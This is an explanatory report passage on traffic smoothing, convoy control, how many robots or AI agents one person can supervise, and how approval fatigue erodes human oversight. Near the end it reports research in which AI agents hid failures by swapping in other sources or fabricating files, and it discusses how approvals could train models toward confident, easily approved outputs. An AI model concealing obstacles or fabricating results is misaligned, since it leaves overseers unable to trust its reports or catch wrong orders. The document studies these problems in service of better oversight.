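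The method doesn't need automation. In the second run, a trained driver followed spoken speed instructions and cut the variation in speed by about half. When the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, the wave came back. In the third run, the car worked out the average speed from its own recent driving. It reduced the variation by 55%, but a second wave formed, which the controller also damped, and throughput fell by 2.5%. Relying on its own estimate protected the car from a wrong instruction but smoothed traffic less completely than the best set speed did.

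### From the ring to the motorway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes a five-day test with 100 specially equipped cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) sets out the design, which combined a central speed planner with a separate controller in each car. Some cars accepted direct requests for acceleration, while in others the researchers could only change the cruise-control settings.

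*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analyzed one of these cars during one morning rush hour, using roadside cameras to track the surrounding traffic. The variance in speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. In another lane, which had no controlled car, the wave passed straight through. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the controlled car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5% higher than ahead.

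A simple calculation shows how the benefit might disappear. Suppose a controlled car halves a disturbance and each human driver behind it increases the disturbance by 5%. After 15 drivers the disturbance is larger than it was originally, and after 30 it is more than twice its original size. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, or roughly one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. Real drivers amplify disturbances by different amounts and change lanes, but the calculation suggests that the spacing of the controlled cars matters as much as how steady they are.

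The controlled cars still damped waves near them on the motorway, but they didn't produce the near-complete calm seen on the ring. This isn't surprising, because a wave on a ring keeps coming back to the controlled car, whereas a motorway brings new waves and new drivers. Energy savings also seem to have carried over, but they were smaller. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, compared with fuel savings of 22% to 43% on the ring. These figures come from different measurements, so the drop is only approximate. Hayat and colleagues concentrated on speed variance, and we can't tell from their run whether the increase in throughput carried over.

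The motorway also exposed a problem that the ring had not. The front sensor sometimes lost the car ahead, as can happen on a bend or a slope. If the controller assumed that the missing car was still travelling at its last measured speed, it could underestimate the speed of the traffic and let its own car fall back. The gap would then be too large for the sensor to find the car ahead and correct the error. The researchers therefore made the assumed gap grow gradually, which let the car speed up until its sensor detected the car ahead again. In normal operation, they also kept the central planner's target speed within a range around the speed of the car ahead, which limited the harm a wrong target could do.

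The 100-car test also used controllers that learn by trial and error in simulation, which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. Some newer work has been tested only in simulation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) places a learned controller third in a simulated line, behind a car that replays recorded speeds and among models of human drivers. Massow and colleagues (2026) also simulated their closely spaced platoons. *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control for Dissipating Stop-and-Go Waves* (2022) used physical vehicles, but they were six miniatures on a 17.5-metre track. The earlier experience with the Intelligent Driver Model is a good reason to wait for road tests before trusting these results.

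### Convoys with a human leader

The driver at the front of a convoy has far more authority over the vehicles that follow than a steady car has in ordinary traffic. Milanés and colleagues describe the European Union's SARTRE project (Safe Road Trains for the Environment), in which a professional driver in the first vehicle took responsibility for the whole platoon. The idea came from CHAUFFEUR, an earlier European project. The US Army's leader-follower trucks use a similar arrangement, in which soldiers drive the first truck and driverless trucks follow.

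A driver leading automated vehicles has to consider how hard the followers can brake. The controller in Milanés and colleagues' cars could not command braking harder than 0.28 g. Suppose the leader brakes at 0.5 g from 25 metres per second. It stops in about 64 metres, while a follower limited to 0.28 g needs about 114. At a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the follower starts only 15 metres behind, so it would hit the leader even if it reacted instantly, unless its own driver intervened. If nobody is in the follower, either the automatic system has to be able to brake at full force or the leader has to avoid braking hard.

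Hayat and colleagues' controller relied less on the leader's restraint. It calculated how far the car ahead would travel in an emergency stop, added the gap between the cars minus a safety margin, and kept its own car slow enough to stop within that distance. This works as long as the sensor readings and the assumed braking limits are right.

Other traffic can also come between a follower and its leader. When a car merged into a two-car platoon during Milanés and colleagues' tests, the time gap fell to 0.42 seconds. The follower braked and restored its 1.1-second gap within a few seconds. When that car left, the follower sped up smoothly to rejoin the leader.

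Steering errors can build up even at a constant speed. Suppose each vehicle follows the track of the one ahead and misses it by a random amount, typically 10 centimetres. A follower's distance from the leader's track is then the sum of its own miss and those of the followers ahead of it. Independent misses partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of followers and reaches 30 centimetres at the ninth. A consistent bias adds up in full, so if every follower steers 5 centimetres too far left, the ninth will be 45 centimetres off. This is the previous section's case of a gain of 1, where the error can grow without limit as the line gets longer.

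If each follower instead steers along the leader's recorded track, it doesn't pass its error to the vehicles behind it. The ninth follower, like the first, is then typically 10 centimetres off in the first case and 5 in the second. This requires an accurate record of the track and a way for each vehicle to locate itself on it.

Steering straight at the vehicle ahead, without recording its track at all, is worse because the followers cut corners. If the leader drives steadily round a circle of radius *R* and each vehicle points at the one ahead from a distance *L*, Pythagoras' theorem gives the radius of the *n*th follower's path as

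√(*R*² − *nL*²)

On a bend with a 50-metre radius and with 10 metres between vehicles, the first follower runs about 1 metre inside the leader's path. The tenth runs more than 11 metres inside it, which would put it well off the tarmac on most roads. This happens even when the leader drives perfectly and none of the vehicles makes a random error.

A recorded track stops followers from adding to one another's errors, but it doesn't correct the leader's. If the leader drifts half a metre towards a ditch, every follower will steer to match. They need another reference to avoid this. In a 1997 demonstration in California that Milanés and colleagues mention, eight automated cars used radio mainly to control their speed and spacing, and steered mainly by magnetic markers in the road. Such markers can keep a follower in its lane when the leader drifts, but the follower would need its own copy of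 the route to detect that the leader has taken the wrong exit.

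## How many machines can one person direct?

A convoy driver can lead ten automated trucks with hardly more effort than two, because the trucks behind her need no further input. But most robots and AI agents need their leader's attention again when they get stuck, finish a task, or encounter something the order didn't cover. How many one person can direct depends on how often this happens and how long each interruption takes to handle.

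The usual estimate of this number, the fan-out, builds on the idea of neglect tolerance, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use to work out how much free time a robot leaves its operator. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below a set level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to good performance. The estimate is

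fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its leader's attention. While it works, she has time to deal with five others, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6.

Six agents at 4 minutes each keep her busy for the full 24 minutes that one agent takes to work and be ready to work again. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Here, 70% of 24 minutes is about 17 minutes, enough for four agents.

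Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide activity time by interaction time instead. Activity time runs from the moment a robot gets an order until it stops making progress or gets another order, so it includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. A car moves while its driver steers, and nobody can safely ignore it for long. Its activity time is therefore barely longer than its interaction time, and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may stand idle for a day while somebody sets it up and then run for months.

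If the agent in the example keeps working while its leader attends to it, its activity time is 24 minutes and the fan-out is again 6. If it stops while she reads its work, the activity time is 20 minutes and the fan-out is 5. She still looks after six agents in the second case, but only five are working at any moment.

Olsen and Wood chose activity time because their first measurements of neglect time were too high. They had put robots in random places with random goals and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. Real operators stepped in sooner, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. How long a machine works alone therefore depends partly on the person directing it.

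### When machines have to wait

The simple estimate assumes that the leader attends to each agent as soon as it needs her. If all six agents in the example start together, they will all need her at minute 20, and the last will wait another 20 minutes. After that first round, they would come back one at a time, with no queue, if every visit took exactly 4 minutes and every run exactly 20. But real tasks vary in length, so requests keep bunching up.

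Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 4 minutes of waiting, the example becomes 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, so the leader can direct three agents instead of six. Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the leader helps another, and the time before she notices that it needs help. The time she spends remembering what a machine was doing counts as interaction time. If that added 2 minutes per visit to the original 4 minutes of interaction, the fan-out would be 20/(6 + 4) + 1 = 3.

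To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a strike mission. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Problems that nobody had noticed caused an average wait of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The 36% drop occurred when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the display, so these percentages are rough.

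More help from the computer didn't always reduce waiting. One version of the display predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. In the busier scenario, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and couldn't effectively control even the four they had.

### Can better scheduling raise the limit?

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes from mathematics and simulations that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the simple estimate, NT/IT + 1. This makes the estimate a lower limit on team capacity when tasks vary, which seems to conflict with Cummings and Mitchell, who treat it as an ideal that people fall short of.

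Some of the gain comes from choosing which robot to help first. Suppose two robots ask for help at once, one needing 10 minutes and the other 5. If the operator takes the longer job first, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, 25 in total. If she takes the shorter job first, they are out of action for 5 and 15 minutes, 20 in total.

*Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2006) extends this to requests that arrive at different times. With two robots, the operator should drop the first job for a new one only if the new job's length plus twice the delay between the two requests is less than the first job's length. If she is 2 minutes into a 10-minute job, she should carry on when a 7-minute request arrives, because the sum is 11, but switch for a 5-minute request, because the sum is 9. The rule assumes that she must restart the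 interrupted job from the beginning.

They then simulated 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 units and counted how many a person could help within that time. Some requests took about 5 units, some 25 and some 45. Dividing 180 by the average of 25 gives 7.2 robots. An operator who took requests in order of arrival helped 6.6 robots on average, while one who followed the rule helped 11.06. When every request took about 15 units, the same division gave 12 robots and the rule gave 11.55, so the large gain depended on requests varying in length.

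The operator helped more robots by putting off the slow cases, but Mau and Dolan warn that long tasks may wait a very long time. Helping the quick cases first is a poor rule for a leader worried about her own mistakes. An agent that has built a lot on a false premise probably needs more of her time than one with a quick question, so the rule would tend to leave it until last.

The two findings can both be true because they are about different questions. Suppose the leader in the original example takes on a seventh agent. Each agent now works for 20 minutes, waits for 4 and gets 4 minutes of attention. The cycle lasts 28 minutes, just long enough for seven visits, so a team of seven is feasible. But the average number of agents at work is 7 × 20/28, or 5, the same as with six agents. If the times vary, the extra agent may use some of the leader's time when no other agent needs her, and the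 team may get slightly more done. Whether seven is too many depends on what happens to an agent while it waits. A coding agent with a question can usually sit idle, but a drone that has strayed into range of enemy fire needs attention immediately.

The simulations also assume that every robot can report how long its problem will take to fix and that the operator follows the list. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the waiting came from problems that people hadn't noticed, and reordering the queue can't help with those. A list that shows the operator which machine needs her next might help if the machine can detect that something is wrong, but an agent working from a wrong figure supplied by its leader usually can't detect the error.

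### How many robots people managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with races in which groups of eight people at identical computers competed for cash prizes by using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. In earlier trials without a contest, some people had simply put in the time and collected their pay. Of the three kinds of robot, the simplest drove straight towards its goal and stopped at any obstacle, the second could bounce off obstacles, and the third planned a route around those within range of its sensors. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

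| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The best robots in the easier maze had a fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once, of about nine. This was eight times the fan-out of the worst robots on the small display, where people had to scroll to see the whole maze. A figure for how many machines one person can direct therefore means little without details of the machine, the task and the screen.

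When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simplest robots without making them any smarter, the fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, but the operator doesn't think any faster. The same may apply to language agents. If a new model does the same work in half the time but gets stuck at the same points, its neglect time halves, and the fan-out in the original example falls from 6 to 3.5.

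Eighteen robots were far more than most people could use, and Olsen and Wood didn't test whether a smaller team would have done better. Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the team size in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people directed two, four, six and eight simulated robots in separate sessions. In each session, they had eight minutes to get as many objects as possible out of a maze before it blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a robot's camera image.

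Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, but teams of eight did not clearly collect more than teams of six. The teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than the teams of two, although they fetched more from deep inside the maze. They also lost more robots in the explosion than the teams of two and four. With one point added for each object and one subtracted for each lost robot, teams of four to six scored best, but a smaller team would be better if a robot cost more than the objects it fetched.

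Crandall and Cummings then checked whether measurements from one team size could predict this result. The simple formula gave higher estimates when people already had more robots. People with only two kept adjusting the robots' routes, so the measured neglect time was short, while people with eight were too busy to interfere and left each robot alone for longer. Adding waiting time made the predictions more consistent but too low. None of the four methods they tried reliably predicted a best size of four to six. A manager who measures how long her staff leave two agents alone could easily misjudge how many they could handle.

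*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes a rescue experiment in which two people together directed 24 simulated robots. The robots explored on their own while the operators watched small video pictures, looked for victims and marked them on a map. In half of the 24 pairs, each operator directed 12 robots, while in the other half the two operators shared all 24. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, victims missed or errors.

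Sharing did lower the workload people reported, especially for the busier member of each pair. Among the pairs that shared, those that talked more made fewer errors. A second person may catch a mistake the first missed, and a lone leader doesn't have that check. Every pair had the same number of robots, so the experiment doesn't show whether 12 per person was too many.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) question whether a high fan-out is worth having. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, they compared people working alone with people in pairs. In one task, operators used six robots to search five buildings for bombs. People working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots in use, while those in pairs kept 2.19 each. The number of bombs found per person didn't differ significantly, but only eight people worked alone, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

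In a harder task with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone. The pairs apparently had attention to spare. Whetten and colleagues' simulations suggest that teams whose operators keep some capacity in reserve can do better than teams working at their limit. A leader needs spare attention to notice that an order was wrong, and she won't have it if her team is sized to keep her fully occupied.

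### One commander and more than a hundred vehicles

The largest trials took place outdoors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme, in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns on army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed a swarm that included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, though numbers varied between shifts.

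Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can direct a hundred vehicles. They estimated two commanders' workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates reached the level they class as overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used a model's average for the visual part of the workload. An average can't show moments when a commander had too much to look at, which seem likely with that many vehicles. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, so a new operator might find the job much harder.

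These numbers are more than ten times the best team size in Crandall and Cummings's maze, mainly because the commander rarely dealt with one vehicle at a time. He could order a survey of a building, and software would choose suitable drones nearby and send them. The team had also written a mission plan beforehand and rehearsed it in simulation. In the formula, the units that needed his attention were groups and tactics, which were far fewer than the vehicles. The orchestrator in an AI system does something similar when it splits one order among many subagents.

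Other team members were assigned to watch for safety problems and change the batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. On one shift the swarm had 71 real drones. If all of them had flown continuously on 15-minute batteries, somebody would have had to change one about every 13 seconds. Another paper from the programme, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divides the human team into five roles, including a swarm operator, an engineer who looks after the swarm's health and an officer who can lead the support staff in the field. In that team, the swarm commander planned the mission but did not command the swarm directly. A ratio of one person to a hundred machines therefore counts only the person giving orders, and keeping the machines working takes more people.

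### How many coding agents?

Software developers now face the same problem. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight most often ran three agents. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one described giving small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. These are self-reported habits, so they don't show that three is the best number.

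They are close to the peaks of four or more agents that most OpenAI researchers reach, but well below the 50 that an engineer on Amazon's Kiro team may run. By the formula, if each of 50 agents needs 4 minutes of attention, it has to work alone for 196 minutes. If it can work alone for only 20 minutes, the engineer can give it about 24 seconds of attention. The Kiro engineers get around this partly by having agents review and fix one another's code, so other agents handle some of the interaction that would otherwise take the engineer's time.

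The amount of attention an agent needs also depends on how thoroughly the leader checks its work. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. An agent that wrote at the lower rate for 20 minutes would produce 2,800 lines. A person reading 40 lines per minute would need 70 minutes to read them, which gives a fan-out of 20/70 + 1, or about 1.3. The real fan-out would be higher, because agents spend much of their time searching and running tests. A leader could direct six such agents by giving each one 4 minutes, but in that time she could read at most 160 of its 2,800 lines, or about 6%.

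Better tools can help people keep track of their agents. Long and colleagues built one that helps developers divide up the work, records what each agent has done and shows which agents are waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers did similar short tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished tickets (small assigned pieces of work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone off course.

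This experiment varied the tool, not the number of agents. To find the best team size for coding, researchers would have to give the same people two, four, six and eight agents on comparable tasks, as Crandall and Cummings did with robots. They would have to count mistakes that reached the finished software as well as tickets closed, since a developer can close more tickets by checking less.

### What a full team does with a wrong order

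Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, whether or not their orders are correct. Suppose the leader in the original example sends all six agents the same false figure at once. Each works for 20 minutes before her first scheduled check, so together they do 120 minutes of wrong work. A single agent would have done 20 minutes.

Starting the agents one at a time would reduce the damage. If she spent 4 minutes setting up each agent, she would be due to check the first just as the sixth started. By then the six would have worked for 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 minutes, or one agent-hour in total. She could also spot the mistake in the first agent's work before the last agent had acted on it.

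More capable agents make the potential loss grow faster than the team. A team at full capacity has NT/IT + 1 agents, and each can do NT minutes of wrong work before the first look, so the total is

NT × (NT/IT + 1)

The total therefore grows roughly with the square of the neglect time.

| Time each agent runs alone | Fan-out with 4 minutes of attention | Wrong work before the first look |
|---|---|---|
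| 20 minutes | 6 | 2 agent-hours |
| 40 minutes | 11 | 7 agent-hours 20 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 21 | 28 agent-hours |

If agents can run four times as long without help, the leader can direct three and a half times as many, but one wrong order to all of them can then waste 14 times as much work. Experiments on people operating robots give little guidance about this risk. Crandall and Cummings, like Cummings and Mitchell, gave their machines independent tasks, so a bad order to one robot did not mislead the rest.

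The table also holds only if the leader notices her mistake when she first checks the agents' work. If she still believes her figure, she will see that each agent has used it as she asked and send all six back to work. Each further 24-minute round adds two agent-hours.

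## What mistakes do people make when they direct many machines?

People with more machines than they can manage could leave some idle, but most don't. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) looked at how 16 people had directed teams of two to eight robots in the maze rescue task from the previous section. Scores again peaked with teams of four to six. Anyone with eight robots could have matched the score for six by leaving two outside the maze, but only three people used fewer robots than they had.

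On average, operators with eight robots sent more than six of them into the building in the first minute. In the last minute, they hurried to turn back robots that had not yet collected anything. Operators with only two robots also sent in more robots than could collect an object, but they usually had time to correct the mistake, while those with eight ran out of time and lost more robots.

### Choosing the next machine

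Crandall and colleagues tried to fix this by having a computer work out which robot the operator should help next. For each minute of the mission, their model ranked four conditions in which a robot might need attention, such as having no goal. Four conditions can be ranked in 24 ways, so an eight-minute mission has about 110 billion (24⁸) possible schedules. A search program started with 35 schedules, favoured the better ones and varied them. The schedule it found gave low priority to sending in more robots during the last three minutes. The model predicted that this schedule would raise the score for eight robots by nearly three points.

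Twelve new people then directed eight robots using three versions of the display. In the first, they chose each robot themselves. In the second, the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, but people could ignore it. In the third, they pressed a button marked "Next" and the computer chose for them.

The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were lowest when the computer chose, but the three versions didn't differ significantly, and an experiment with 12 people could have missed a real difference. The case for using advice as guidance therefore depends partly on what people preferred. Eight of the 12 liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the computer's choices least. Several said the highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed. But people reported a lower workload when the computer chose.

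The commands did no better partly because people lost awareness when they switched robots. People who choose a robot themselves have usually just seen why it needs help, but when the computer chooses, they have to work that out. Each visit took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer chose. An operator who made 60 visits in an eight-minute mission would lose 96 seconds, a fifth of the mission, though she would save some time by not having to choose.

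The other reason is that the model could be wrong. When the computer only made recommendations, people's choices matched them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw no advice. They used their own judgment for much of the mission, which limits the damage from bad advice. Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide operators without dictating their choices, because even a good model will sometimes fail.

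### Trusting the aid too much

Optional advice is safe only if people still check the situation themselves. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid occasionally failed to give a warning. When that happened, people with the aid missed 41% of the events, while people without it missed 3% of the same events.

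The aid could still be worth having. Suppose people always respond to its warnings and miss 41% of the events it fails to report. If it fails to report 5% of events, the person and the aid together miss about 2%, fewer than the person would miss alone. The aid would stop helping if it failed to report more than about 7%.

This arithmetic works poorly when the error is the leader's own. The reviewer agent in the aircraft-manufacturer example would have overlooked any wrong figure that fitted the rest of the text, and its approval could only have made the leader less likely to check.

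### Giving orders on old information

While an operator deals with one machine, what she knows about the others goes out of date. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a study in which people who took over a vehicle remotely needed 161 seconds on average. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.6 kilometres in that time. If the operator helps three vehicles in a row, her information about a fourth is about eight minutes old when she gives it an order.

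Instructions built into software also go out of date, as Crandall and colleagues found by accident. Their model used timings from the first experiment, in which people took an average of 20 seconds to find each city on the map. Before the second experiment, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the average fell to 15 seconds. The model's prediction of the team's performance was then quite inaccurate. The model's best schedule stayed the same, but the researchers calculated that larger changes in search time would have required a different one.

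### A wrong input at Amazon

On 28 February 2017, a single command disabled much of Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), at 9:37 in the morning an authorized employee investigating a slow billing system followed an established procedure to remove a small number of servers. The employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the tool removed more servers than intended.

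Those servers supported two other parts of S3, one that tracked where every object in the region was stored and one that assigned space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, so the restart took longer than expected. S3 didn't return to normal until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 also failed, including some that customers used to start new servers.

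The employee had the authority to give this bad order, and the tool carried it out at scale because it could not distinguish a large but correct number of servers from a mistaken one. Amazon later made the tool remove servers more slowly and block any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. These limits apply to every order, so they work even when the person giving it is certain it is right.

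The outage also made it harder for people to get the information they needed to respond to it. Staff updated Amazon's public status page through a console that depended on S3, so they couldn't change the entries for individual services until 11:37. Until then, they posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page. Customers who looked only at the individual entries saw old information for two hours.

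### Hundreds of cars with the same question

In 2005, Nickerson and Skiena worked through a problem that robotaxi companies would later face. They imagined one operator with three self-driving vehicles that can't handle traffic circles alone. The operator can steer only one vehicle at a time, so the vehicles have to travel far enough apart that two never enter circles at once. If other traffic might push them closer together, the operator should send them through the city one at a time. If the vehicles can pull over and wait their turn, they can travel together.

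Waymo's driverless taxis can block the road when they stop to wait for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited.

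According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the failed signals.

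A remote-help team can serve a large fleet because cars usually get stuck at different times. If each of 800 cars needs a minute of help every four hours, an average of three or four need help at any moment. If a power cut makes each car need help every 20 minutes, the average rises to 40. A company staffed for an ordinary day would fall behind almost at once, even though no car was malfunctioning. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

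The leader's mistake was keeping a standing instruction after it had gone out of date. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for them. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

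Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking an area replaces many separate decisions with one, so a mistake could affect every car there. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of attention advice, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote help.

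### Approving without reading

People who direct coding agents get a stream of requests for confirmation and tend to answer them too quickly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI also describes users who approve commands they don't fully understand, because of fatigue or lack of expertise.

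Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A leader with six agents that each ask for permission every three minutes would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

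The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for an obviously dangerous command is very low.

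In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task, which suggests they read a plan more critically than a single command.

People also seem to review finished code less strictly as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each reviewed such code at least ten times. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, perhaps because reviewers had more work waiting.

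Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, and the typical AI-written change didn't get smaller. But the agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Even by the end of the period, most reviews did not result in approval.

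### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures reinforce one another. A person who supervises agents has her own work to finish, and she must also judge their actions from long records that pile up faster than she can read them. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The more work she hands over, the less she practices it herself, and the less able she becomes to notice when an agent does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because automation leaves people least prepared for the rare failures in which they are most needed.

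Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of a model, which didn't happen with older machines. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans, which are easier to approve without thought. The next version would then make its overseers even less careful.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of automation, essay writing and coding to support the claim that people lose attention and skill, but they present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. This explains why the task is harder, but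 it doesn't show that people can't learn it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that delegation between agents weakens an operator's understanding of what is going on, so having an operator doesn't guarantee oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. A run of missed errors could prompt a break or a change of reviewer, and the counts would also provide better evidence. They also suggest asking people to write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, which makes it harder to just go along with it.

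### What agents leave out of their reports

Even an attentive leader depends on what her agents report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that hit an obstacle hid the failure, for instance by replacing unavailable sources with others or by fabricating files.

An obstacle is often the first sign that an order was wrong. Suppose a leader asks an agent to summarize last year's sales from a file that a colleague has deleted. If the agent reports that the file is missing, she learns that her premise was false. But if it uses an older file without telling her, she gets a plausible summary of the wrong year, and if she passes that to five other agents, they will all build on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent reports such problems by asking it to summarize a deliberately deleted file. They also suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the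 raw log of what it did.

### The case for selective attention

Approving fewer steps individually may be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and watch for signs of trouble. The high rejection rate for plans fits this view, since reviewing a plan can catch a mistake before an agent acts on it.

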